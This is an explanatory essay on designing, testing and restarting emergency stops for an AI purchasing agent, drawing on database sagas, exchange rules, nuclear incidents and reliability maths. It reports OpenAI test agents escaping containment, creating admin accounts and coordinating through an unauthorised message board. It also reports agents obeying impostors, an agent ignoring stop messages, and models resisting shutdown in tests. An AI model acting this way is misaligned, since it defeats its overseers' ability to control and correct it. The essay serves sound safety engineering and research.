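*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes a way to keep long database transactions from holding locks for a long time and delaying shorter ones. A long transaction is split into a sequence of smaller ones, and other work can run between them. The database system guarantees that either all the smaller transactions finish or compensating transactions make up for those that finished.

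If the steps are *T*₁ to *T*ₙ and their compensations are *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, a saga that completes runs

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ,

and one that fails after step *j* runs

*T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁.

Compensating for a step doesn't erase it. A refund leaves the original charge on the bank statement, and somebody may have acted on that charge before the refund appeared. Some steps, such as emailing a confidential bid to a competitor, can't be compensated for. If a legitimate job includes such a step, that step should come as late as possible, after the steps that might fail.

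### One order, stopped halfway

Suppose the agent is buying 500 bearings at $8 each when the stop fires.

| Step | Compensation | State at the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the bearings | Release the reservation | Done |
| Pay $4,000 | Get a refund | Paid, but the reply never arrived |
| Book delivery for $150 | Cancel the booking | Not started |
| Enter the delivery date in the stock plan | Delete the date | Not started |

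The log shows that the agent was about to pay but not whether it did. Staff look up the payment by its key and find that it went through. They can finish the order by booking the delivery for $150, or undo it by getting a refund and releasing the reservation. If the supplier charges 10% for a returned order, undoing it costs $400 and the factory still needs bearings.

If they go back, they should get the refund first. Otherwise the supplier could sell the bearings to someone else while it still has the money.

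After an ordinary crash, finishing a half-done order is usually easier than undoing it. After an emergency stop, someone first has to check that the company wants the order, since it may be part of what went wrong. They need to check whether the supplier is approved, whether the price is normal and whether the factory needs 500 bearings. At ten minutes each, the 20 half-done orders would take one person more than three hours, so orders for parts that the factory is about to run out of should be checked first.

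### Who runs the compensation

The agent can't cancel or refund anything once it has lost its access. Even with access, it would be a poor choice to handle this, because the fault that caused a bad payment could also affect the refund.

The stopping program has ten seconds to cancel open orders before the agent is fully halted. A recovery program can then work through the rest of the log more slowly. Its credentials should only let it look up orders, cancel them and request refunds to the account that paid. A fault in the recovery program could cancel good orders, but it couldn't spend money.

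Compensations can fail too, for example because a supplier's website is down or the supplier refuses a refund. The recovery program should log each compensation, give it an idempotency key, and pass it to a person after several failed attempts. Developers have to write compensations before any emergency, ideally when they give the agent a new kind of action, because they will then notice if the action has no compensation and can decide whether to allow it.

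### Cancel-on-disconnect

If the connection to a supplier is down, the recovery program can't cancel anything there. Financial exchanges deal with this by cancelling a trader's orders when they lose contact with the trader.

Cboe, which runs several US exchanges, cancels a member's open orders if it receives no messages from the member for two heartbeat intervals. The shortest interval is five seconds, so the orders can be cancelled ten seconds after the connection fails. Cboe does this to prevent a telecommunications failure from leaving orders in an unknown state. It tells members to choose an interval that suits the speed and reliability of their connection. The member gets reports of the cancellations after reconnecting.

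Exchanges differ on which orders to keep when a trader disconnects. CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* describes a service that is on by default for new users and keeps orders meant to last until a set date or until the trader cancels them. The Toronto exchange also keeps orders meant for the market's close, according to TSX's *Cancel on Disconnect*. A contributor to the industry forum discussion *Behavior on Abnormal Disconnect* prefers to set the rule for each order, because traders probably want some kinds to survive, such as stop-loss orders, which limit a trader's losses if the price moves the wrong way.

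The manufacturer could make a similar arrangement with its suppliers. If the gate's heartbeat stopped for a minute, a supplier would cancel any unshipped order not marked as essential. This would work even if nobody at the manufacturer was awake.

The rule would not affect goods already on the road or a faulty agent that stayed connected. The stop also has to break the connection in a way that triggers the rule. CME's service responds to involuntary disconnections, so an orderly logout might not trigger it. Toronto's exchange unblocks the trader's session automatically after a brief period, which is convenient after a network fault. After an emergency stop, however, a supplier should keep the agent blocked until a person at the manufacturer confirms that it may buy again.

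### Resetting is not restarting

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machines, requires a stop to hold until someone deliberately resets it by hand, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*. The reset may only permit a restart, which someone must then begin with a separate command. Otherwise, a worker still clearing a jam could lose a hand when a colleague released the button.

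IDEC, which makes emergency stop switches, quotes the standard's requirement that the reset be an intentional human action. Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* adds that people may reset the stop only at the device where someone triggered it, not from a central control room. Someone standing at the device is more likely to see whether the danger has passed.

For the purchasing agent, releasing the stop should change the stored state from halted to released and do nothing else. The scheduler and the queue workers should stay off until a second command starts them. If an event reaches the inbox every ten seconds, 25,920 events will be waiting after a three-day halt. Most will be out-of-date prices and stock readings, but one could be the fake invoice that caused the trouble.

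Staff should copy the inbox for the investigators, remove the stale events and let the agent start from current prices and stock levels. They should also read the notes the agent saved for itself, which may still contain the plan it was following when it went wrong.

Under the software version of Pilz's rule, whoever releases the agent has to check the source of the alarm. If the bank raised it, the bank should confirm that the problem is over. A "release all" button on a dashboard would let someone clear several alarms without checking each one.

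### Who may release the agent

Anyone at the company should be able to stop the agent, but only a few people should be able to release it, because a mistaken release could bankrupt the company, which is worse than missing some purchases after a mistaken stop. The purchasing manager has a factory to supply and will want the agent back soon, so a second person who isn't responsible for production should also have to approve the release.

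Both need to know what tripped the stop and whether the stop worked. In 1983, staff at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey restarted a reactor without noticing that its automatic shutdown had failed. Both also need to know that somebody has checked the outstanding payments. If the agent tripped at its $56,000 set point and nobody has checked any of those payments, the total is still $56,000 and the agent will trip again immediately.

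After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI revised its response plan. It says the new plan has clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

### Saving evidence

Some evidence disappears much sooner than the rest. Killing a process discards its memory, and restarting the server may delete temporary files. Logs last until the system overwrites them, which may take a week or a month. Investigators should collect the evidence in roughly that order and copy it to storage that the agent could never write to.

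For an AI agent, they also need the exact text the model received, the model's version, the results of its tool calls and its messages to sub-agents. The model's provider and the suppliers may hold some of this, so the company should quickly ask them to keep it.

Saved files helped OpenAI discover the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after discovering its own break-in, so the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

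### Replacing credentials

Before the restart, the company has to replace every credential the agent could have read, even if there is no sign that the agent used it. This includes token-signing keys, since anyone who has one can make new tokens. On 19 July, agents in a separate test run at OpenAI regained administrator access with key material left over from the earlier activity.

Responders also have to look for accounts the agent created. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts its agents had made. It also began fully rebuilding the affected server cluster, which is safer than trying to find and reverse every change.

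The company should remove leftover accounts before it replaces any credentials, because new credentials are of little use if a leftover account can read them. It should then replace the signing keys and the payment credential before the purchasing agent's 40 supplier logins, which would take ten hours at 15 minutes each.

### Returning access in stages

A software circuit breaker sits between a program and a service the program calls, and after a stop it tests the service before resuming normal traffic. After, say, five failed calls in a row, the breaker opens and refuses all further calls. After a while it becomes "half-open" and lets a trial request through. If the trial succeeds, the breaker closes and normal traffic resumes. If the trial fails, the breaker opens again for another wait. This prevents thousands of waiting requests from overwhelming a service that has just recovered.

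An emergency stop can use trial requests too, but a person, rather than a timer, should start them. The test also has to be stricter than a circuit breaker's, which counts any proper answer as a success. A supplier's website will confirm an order even if it is for the wrong part, so somebody has to check that each trial order was correct.

The purchasing agent could get its access back like this.

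| Stage | What the agent can do | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | Read prices and suggest orders, which nobody sends | People find no fault in 100 suggestions |
| Trial orders | Buy from one supplier, up to $200 an order, with a person approving each | 50 correct orders |
| Restricted | Buy from more suppliers, up to $500 a minute | 300 more correct orders |
| Running | Spend up to $2,000 a minute | |

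These numbers are only examples, but there is a simple way to judge how much a clean record proves. If the agent makes a bad order with probability *p* each time, independently, then the chance of *n* good orders in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *p*, with 95% confidence, of about

3 ÷ *n*.

Fifty good orders show only that the fault rate is probably below 6%, and 300 show that it is probably below 1%. At two orders a minute, a 1% fault rate still means more than one bad order an hour, so the stop conditions have to be active from the first trial.

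Trials can also miss faults that appear only under normal conditions. For example, an agent might handle one supplier correctly but confuse prices when it works with two at once. The restricted stage therefore adds suppliers as well as money.

### OpenAI's restart in July 2026

OpenAI restarted its cyber tests in July 2026 before it understood why it had needed to stop them. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July, and within six hours they had rebuilt the internal server the agents had taken over. They removed a login shared by many test runs, blocked the fault that had given the agents administrator rights and limited the requests agents could make.

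OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. By about 4 p.m. that day, they had rebuilt the unauthorised message board they had been using to communicate.

Rebuilding the server had wiped the original board as a side effect. The leaders handling the incident didn't know how important the board was. They fixed the fault they had found but didn't learn why agents in separate test runs were working together, or whether the agents would look for another way out.

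On 6 July, before the tests resumed, the rebuilt server refused three attempts to reach outside addresses. The new limits worked against those attempts, but they were a further warning sign because something was still trying to make outside connections.

A longer halt alone might not have helped, because the agents went on to use flaws that nobody knew about. But they reached the internet within about a day of the restart, so a small trial with someone closely watching the network might well have detected them on 8 July instead of on the 19th.

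### The later pauses

OpenAI was much more careful after it learned of its role in the Hugging Face break-in. According to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it paused frontier models in any run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then decided separately for each type of work whether it could resume.

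OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. The company wanted to use smaller runs first to gather more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards.

OpenAI required stronger isolation from the rest of the system before work involving untrusted code could resume. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Safety and alignment research had priority for moving to the new environments. Even lower-risk cyber tests needed specific approval.

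eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the specific conditions for resuming its largest run. Without knowing them, outsiders can't tell whether the company restarts because it has met those conditions or because competitors are catching up.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed on 1 October without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists communication between isolated tasks, the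 problem the company had missed in July, among the findings.

Attacking the new defences before a restart is a much better test than checking that the old vulnerability is fixed. However, OpenAI ran this test itself. In a separate review earlier in the year, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

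On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risks, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says that it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

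In August, while its highest-risk cyber tests were still paused, AISI publicly committed to three conditions for restarting: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs its tests. On 1 October, it announced that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing. Publishing the conditions in advance let outsiders compare them with what AISI later reported, and would have made it harder to relax them unnoticed.

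## How reliable the stop itself is

An emergency stop is idle until someone needs it, so a fault in it can stay hidden for years. Somebody soon notices if the purchasing agent loses its connection to a supplier, because orders stop going through. But if the program that revokes the agent's payment credential breaks, everything looks normal until the company tries to stop the agent.

Engineers look for faults in safety equipment with proof tests, in which they operate it at regular intervals. They rate the equipment by its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when needed.

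### How testing reduces the risk

Some faults would prevent a stop without raising any alarm. Engineers call these dangerous undetected failures. Suppose they happen at a rate λ and the company tests the stop at intervals of *T*. The stop works just after a successful test. The probability that it has since failed grows steadily and reaches about λ*T* just before the next test, so the average is

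λ*T* ÷ 2.

If λ is 0.02 a year (one failure in 50 years) and the company tests the stop once a year, the stop would fail in one emergency out of 100. Monthly tests would reduce this to about one in 1,200.

The company could instead add a second channel, meaning another complete way to stop the agent that works even if the original one has failed. If the two channels failed independently, the probability that both had failed by time *t* would be (λ*t*)², which averages (λ*T*)² ÷ 3 between tests. With yearly tests, that is only 0.00013. But some faults disable both channels at once, such as an expired certificate that both rely on. If β is the share of such common-cause failures, the simplified formula in Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* becomes, for tests that find every fault,

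((1 − β)λ*T*)² ÷ 3 + βλ*T* ÷ 2.

With a 10% share, this is 0.0001 + 0.0010 = 0.0011. About nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from the shared faults.

| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | Emergencies in which the stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, tested yearly | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| Two channels, tested yearly, 10% common cause | 0.0011 | 1 in 900 |
| One channel, tested monthly | 0.0008 | 1 in 1,200 |
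| Two channels, tested monthly, 10% common cause | 0.00008 | 1 in 12,000 |

Testing one channel every month is slightly better than building a second one and testing both once a year, and probably much cheaper.

The tests have to be thorough, though. Yokogawa's formula for one channel treats the faults that a test can't find as hidden for the equipment's whole life. Suppose the monthly test finds 90% of faults and the company uses the stop for ten years. The probability of failure is then

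(0.9 × 0.02 × 1/12 ÷ 2) + (0.1 × 0.02 × 10 ÷ 2) = 0.011,

which is slightly worse than a complete test once a year. A test that presses the stop button and checks that the dashboard shows "halted" could easily miss more than 10% of faults, because it doesn't check whether the suppliers still accept the agent's logins.

Repair time also adds to the risk if the agent keeps working while the stop is being repaired. The fuller formulas in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) add the average repair time to half the test interval. With monthly tests, half the interval is about 15 days, so a five-day repair raises the risk by a third. The company can avoid this increase by halting the agent until the stop works again.

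### The bands in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). It has one scale for systems that must act no more than once a year and another for those that must act more often or continuously.

| Level | Rare demand: average probability of failure on demand | Frequent or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
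|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The scales differ because proof tests help only if they usually reveal a fault before the next emergency. A stop that is needed every day but tested monthly will probably be needed again long before its next test.

The purchasing agent's enforcement point checks 7,200 calls an hour, so the continuous scale applies to it. A rate of 0.02 failures a year is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is only in the SIL 1 band. The same failure rate in a part that the company rarely needs and tests every month would be in the SIL 3 band. (The number alone doesn't earn a system its level, because the standard also has requirements for how engineers design and build it.)

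### Salem's trip breakers

At the Salem nuclear plant, two circuit breakers fed power to the equipment that held up the reactor's control rods. Opening either one would have dropped the rods and shut the reactor down, but a common-cause failure disabled both channels.

On 22 February 1983, the reactor was at 20% power during startup when the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system sent a shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. According to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, operators shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. Investigators concentrated on why the operators had done so and missed that both breakers had failed.

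Staff then restarted the reactor, and on 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers again failed to open. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Never Isn’t Quite Long Enough* recounts that operators shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later, and that this time workers recognised the problem. Neither failure caused any damage, but *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* notes that no US commercial reactor had previously failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal.

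The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to worn relays that the plant had maintained improperly. The relays were designed to be fail-safe, so a loss of voltage was supposed to make them open the breakers, but that design doesn't help if the mechanism sticks. The breakers had failed before, most recently on 9 January, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. Workers had then applied an unapproved lubricant, which may have made the sticking worse.

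Nobody had a measured failure rate to put into the formula either. The NRC's *Electrical Systems Minutes* (1983) record an official saying that breakers of this kind had not been life-cycle tested.

In July 1983, the NRC required several changes at US plants:

- Staff had to analyse every unplanned shutdown before restarting, using recorded data that would show whether the safety equipment had worked.
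- They had to test safety equipment after maintenance, before returning it to service.
- Many plants had to connect the automatic signal to a second mechanism in each breaker, which uses electric current to open it.
- All plants had to test the shutdown system while the reactor was running, and test its different trip mechanisms separately.

If an employee presses the stop button just as the automatic stop should fire, the agent may halt even though the automatic stop is broken. Before anyone releases the agent, staff should check the logs to see which mechanism cut off its access. They should also test each mechanism with the others switched off, since a working mechanism can hide a fault in another.

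### When the repair tools need the broken network

Computer systems can have common-cause failures that are hard to see in advance, because so many programs rely on the same few services. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down for more than five hours, as Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* reported. Facebook (2021) described how it happened:

1. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command to check the capacity of the backbone, the network that links Facebook's data centres.
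2. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug, and the command disconnected the whole backbone.
3. Facebook's name servers, which let other computers find its websites, take themselves off the internet if they can't reach the data centres. All of them did so.
4. Engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network or the separate emergency one. Many of their repair tools also needed the name servers.

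Facebook had to send engineers to the buildings. They lost more time there because the company had deliberately made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify.

The name servers isolated themselves. This is sensible when one site has a fault, but here every site had the same fault at once.

A stop command sent over the same network would have met the same obstacles that Facebook's engineers faced when they tried to restore the system. If the purchasing company couldn't reach the agent for five hours while the agent could still reach its suppliers, the agent could spend $600,000.

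An emergency stop must not depend on anything it is meant to shut off or anything the agent could break. Companies can easily violate this rule without noticing. For example, the stop button may be on a web page that requires the company's usual login service, so nobody can reach it when that service is down. The stopping program may share a server with the agent, so an agent that uses up all the memory also disables the stop. Or the only person with the bank's emergency number may keep it in an email account that nobody can open.

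The company could keep the stopping program on a separate server with its own internet connection, and print the important phone numbers. A short lease covers many of the remaining failures, because the agent loses its access if no message gets through. To find dependencies nobody has thought of, staff can disconnect the shared services one at a time and try the stop each time.

Facebook accepts a slower recovery from rare outages in return for strict physical security. That may be right for restarting a website, but each minute of delay in an emergency stop can cost the purchasing company $2,000.

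### Stop commands from strangers

A stop that anyone can trigger is also a way to attack the company. A competitor could halt the purchasing agent just before a bid deadline, or halt it every morning until the company gave up using the stop.

Perez cites a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which researchers tried to manipulate AI agents. One agent obeyed a stranger posing as its owner. It accepted an order to shut down, deleted its own files, including its memory and its records of dealings with people, and gave the stranger administrative control. In another test, a manipulated agent tried to get other agents to shut down.

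The shutdown was probably the least harmful part, because a restart could have undone it. The deletion would have destroyed evidence, and the change of control let the impostor decide what happened next. A stop command should therefore only be able to halt the agent, and deleting its files or changing who controls it should require separate authority.

*Agents of Chaos* concludes that agents remain vulnerable if they rely on the identity a person presents rather than on cryptography or several independent checks. The manufacturer could have an employee's device digitally sign the stop command with a private key. The gate would check the signature with the matching public key, which it already has. It wouldn't need to contact the login service, so the check would still work during an outage.

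Each command should also contain a number that never repeats. Otherwise, an attacker who had copied an old release command could send it again during a halt to end it. Replaying an old stop command is much less dangerous because it can only cause a false trip, so the gate can check stop commands less strictly.

However, authentication can make the stop less reliable. If the person on duty can't find the security key in one emergency out of 50, this adds 0.02 to the probability of failure, which is 24 times what the single channel with monthly tests adds. A physical button in a staffed office may be a good second route, since the people in the room can see who presses it.

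### A stop command isn't a chat message

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, couldn't use her phone to stop OpenClaw, an agent program she was running on a Mac mini. She had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved.

Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's explanation that her inbox was so large that the program had to compress the earlier conversation to fit the model's limited memory, and the instruction to wait was lost. The screenshot he described showed Yue asking the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands to delete email.

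A Meta AI director ran to a Mac Mini to stop an AI agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine. The account rests on her own posts and screenshots, and reports differ on the damage. Goldman (2026) wrote in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted her whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails.

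Yue had tested the same workflow for weeks on a small inbox, where it worked. The fault appeared only with a large inbox, so more tests on the small one probably wouldn't have found it.

A stop command sent as a chat message may have to wait until the agent finishes its current run. If the message reaches the model, the model still has to understand it and act on it, so it could misunderstand or ignore the order even if it has no reason to resist.

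OpenClaw (2026) soon expanded the list of phrases that trigger a stop. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw", "please stop" and similar phrases in several languages, as well as the exact words "do not do that". This is an improvement because a fixed trigger doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But the program matches only messages that consist entirely of a listed phrase, so "please stop deleting my email" might not work. If it matched more loosely, an ordinary sentence about stopping an order could halt the agent. A dedicated stop button avoids this problem because pressing it can only mean "stop".

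### Faults that were there from the start

The formula λ*T* ÷ 2 suits a relay that works when new and wears out at a random time, but software doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that software faults are present from the beginning and cause a failure only when a particular input triggers them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, object that the usual methods for calculating the benefit of redundancy "ignore the effects of design faults".

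A serious objection to the numbers above is that some faults appear only under conditions the tests don't create. For example, the stopping program that cancels every order before cutting off access will pass every monthly test with 20 open orders and fail whenever the agent has placed 5,000. No failure rate per year describes this fault, and testing with the same 20 orders every day instead of every month wouldn't reveal it.

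Two separately written versions of the program can still fail on the same input. Littlewood and Strigini explain that an input that makes one version fail is more likely than average to be a hard one, so it is more likely to make the other fail too. Experiments found that a second version improves reliability, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently.

Measuring reliability by running the software takes a very long time if the target is strict. Some aircraft software may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that a single copy with that reliability would run for about 1.1 million years before its first failure. Even 10,000 copies running together would run for about 114 years before one failed.

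Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a simple rule. If someone starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

After two years without a failure, the chance of another two failure-free years is only 50%. Fixing the bugs that testing finds helps less and less, because the bugs that cause failures most often tend to show up first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

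An emergency stop's reliability is easier to test than that of aircraft software, because the stop acts rarely and each test can be quick. Butler and Finelli accept that such systems are, in theory, an exception to their argument that testing cannot establish very high reliability. With one input a month and tests that take a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to show that a system meets their aircraft target. They warn that this is optimistic because real tests usually take longer; at a minute per test, the testing would take 26 years.

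The purchasing company can settle for much less. A run of *n* successes shows a failure probability below about 3 ÷ *n*, so the company needs 3,000 successful stops in a row to show one below 0.001. At a minute each, an automated test could do this in 50 hours. The company would have to start again after any change to the software, because the change could have added a new fault.

These results hold only if the tests resemble real emergencies, which nobody can fully predict. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that computers are now fast enough to run huge numbers of tests. They say the bigger doubts are then whether the test setup is realistic and whether it can distinguish a success from a failure.

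### Keeping one channel simple enough to prove

The best reply to the objection is to make part of the stop so simple that it may have no faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses a system with a complicated channel that probably contains faults and a very simple one that is "possibly perfect".

Two programs tend to fail in the same hard situations, so multiplying their failure probabilities usually gives the wrong probability that both fail. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply the probability that the complicated channel fails by the probability that the simple one contains any fault. This is valid because a program with no faults works in hard situations too. They also make the worst-case assumption that a simple channel with a fault fails whenever the complicated one does.

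Write *P*<sub>A</sub> for the probability that the complicated channel fails when needed, *P*<sub>B</sub> for the probability that the simple one is imperfect, and *C* for the probability that a common cause defeats both. The probability that the whole system fails is then at most

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives an example in which the probability of failure is 0.001 for each channel and 0.00001 for common causes, the lowest value that Britain's nuclear industry lets anyone claim. The total probability of failure is about 0.000011, or 1 in 90,000, and common causes again account for about nine-tenths of it.

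The value for *P*<sub>B</sub> is an assessor's judgement rather than a measurement. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also point out in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels may not be independent. For instance, an assessor who discovers that the company misunderstood the requirements should lose confidence in both channels.

For the purchasing agent, the complicated channel would find the sub-agents, cancel orders and revoke credentials. The simple channel would be a few lines of code at the gate that refuse every request unless the stored state permits it. Code this simple is realistic, since Littlewood and Strigini note that even a nuclear protection system can in principle be a few lines of code with no operating system.

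Engineers can try to prove mathematically that such a program meets its specification. The company might prove that once the stored state is "halted", the gate passes no request from the agent until an authorised person lifts the halt. Unlike a test, the proof covers every possible sequence of requests. Johnson and Butler stress in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only for systems designed with it in mind, so engineers should keep extra features out of the gate from the start.

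A proof can't show that the specification is right. If the agent has a supplier's password and can log in without using the gate, it can keep buying things even though the theorem is true. Littlewood and Strigini add that proofs can contain errors and that they describe a model of the product rather than the product. Tools for checking proofs have improved a great deal since 1993, which reduces the risk of errors in the proof but not the risk of proving the wrong thing. Finding forgotten logins requires testing the real system.

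### Running a drill

A drill runs the whole stop procedure, from detection to restart, with the people who would be on duty in a real emergency. Facebook regularly runs "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It had never simulated losing the backbone, so the drills didn't prepare its engineers for being locked out. But the drills had taught staff to bring services back gradually, and Facebook credits them with a restart that caused no further large failures.

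The purchasing company could run a drill like this:

1. It arranges test accounts with the bank and a few suppliers, so that the drill can't cause real losses, and gets the fallback program ready.
2. Someone sends the agent's fraud monitor a fake series of suspicious payments, without warning the person on duty.
3. That person decides what to do, using the normal alarm and the normal button.
4. After the stop fires, staff try to use each of the agent's credentials and check the suppliers' logs for new calls.
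5. They restart the servers to see whether the agent stays halted.
6. They settle the unfinished orders, release the agent and confirm that they have reconnected everything that they disconnected for the drill.

The set point of $56,000 depends on assumptions that the drill can check.

| What to measure | Acceptable result |
|---|---|
| Time until the detector raises the alarm | 1 minute |
| Time for the person to decide | 10 minutes |
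| Time to cut off access | 1 minute |
| Payments in flight when access ends | $15,000 |
| Error in the payment meter | $5,000 |
| Calls in the suppliers' logs after the cut-off | None |
| Credentials that still work | None |
| State after the servers restart | Halted |

Suppose the drill takes 20 minutes instead of 12, because the person on duty was asleep and then couldn't log in. The correct set point is now

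$100,000 − ($2,000 × 20) − $15,000 − $5,000 = $40,000.

The company should lower it immediately and raise it again only after a faster drill.

Successful drills are weak evidence about rare faults. Twelve in a row show only that the stop probably fails less than about 25% of the time, so the company still needs thousands of automated tests. Drills are more useful for finding mistakes in the design and for giving people practice. Perez notes that vigilance declines when people monitor a process that seldom needs them, and someone who has pressed the stop button before will probably hesitate less.

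For the same reason, the company should vary the drills. It could hold one at 3 a.m., one halfway through a batch of payments, one with 5,000 open orders and one with the office network switched off. Running a full drill every three months and a short automated test of each channel in the other months would take perhaps a few days of work a year.

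## Systems that have a reason to avoid being stopped

An agent that works as designed might still interfere with a stop, because a stop keeps it from doing its task. The manufacturer built its purchasing agent to save money on parts, which the agent can't do while halted. If the agent compares plans by how much they save, it will rate a plan in which it keeps running above one in which someone halts it.

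A system can have a reason to avoid being stopped without any wish to survive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

### Is a goal enough?

Staying in operation helps an agent achieve many different final goals, so philosophers call it an instrumentally convergent goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues conclude in *Corrigibility* (2015) that almost any goal gives an agent an incentive to prevent its own shutdown.

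In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this argument covers only one goal at a time. An agent may have several goals, and if one of them is to respect what people want, resisting a shutdown could set back its goals more than it advances them.

Some researchers support the argument by considering all the reward functions (rules for scoring outcomes) that fit an agent's training equally well, and showing that in some new situations most of them favour staying on. Thorstad replies that an agent isn't equally likely to learn each of these, because training teaches general concepts. An agent that has learned to accept one supplier's cancellations will probably accept another's. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that we learn little about how an agent will behave from knowing what would happen under most rearrangements of its values.

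In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Thorstad describes the most comprehensive test, in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and announced a shutdown partway through. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instructions said that shutdown had priority over everything else.

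Researchers disagree about what causes the resistance. Schlatter and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to eliminate in some systems. A team at Google DeepMind found that it disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply, which suggests that the models had put their task first because the instructions were unclear. Thorstad adds that the resistance was observed in a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of it. The three models in the DeepMind study date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

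Knowing why an agent failed to stop helps predict what future models will do. The reason matters less to a company during an emergency, because an agent that keeps buying after misunderstanding an instruction spends just as much as one that resists being stopped.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found conditions under which an agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot considering an action can take it without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person, who either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is.

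Say the purchasing agent is considering a bulk order of bearings. It estimates a probability of 0.6 that the order would gain the company $10,000 and 0.4 that it would lose $10,000. In thousands of dollars, its options are worth:

- **Acting:** (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2
- **Switching off:** 0
- **Waiting for a person who always judges correctly:** (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

Waiting is best because the person blocks the order only when it would lose money.

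Now suppose the person judges wrongly with probability *e*. A good order goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

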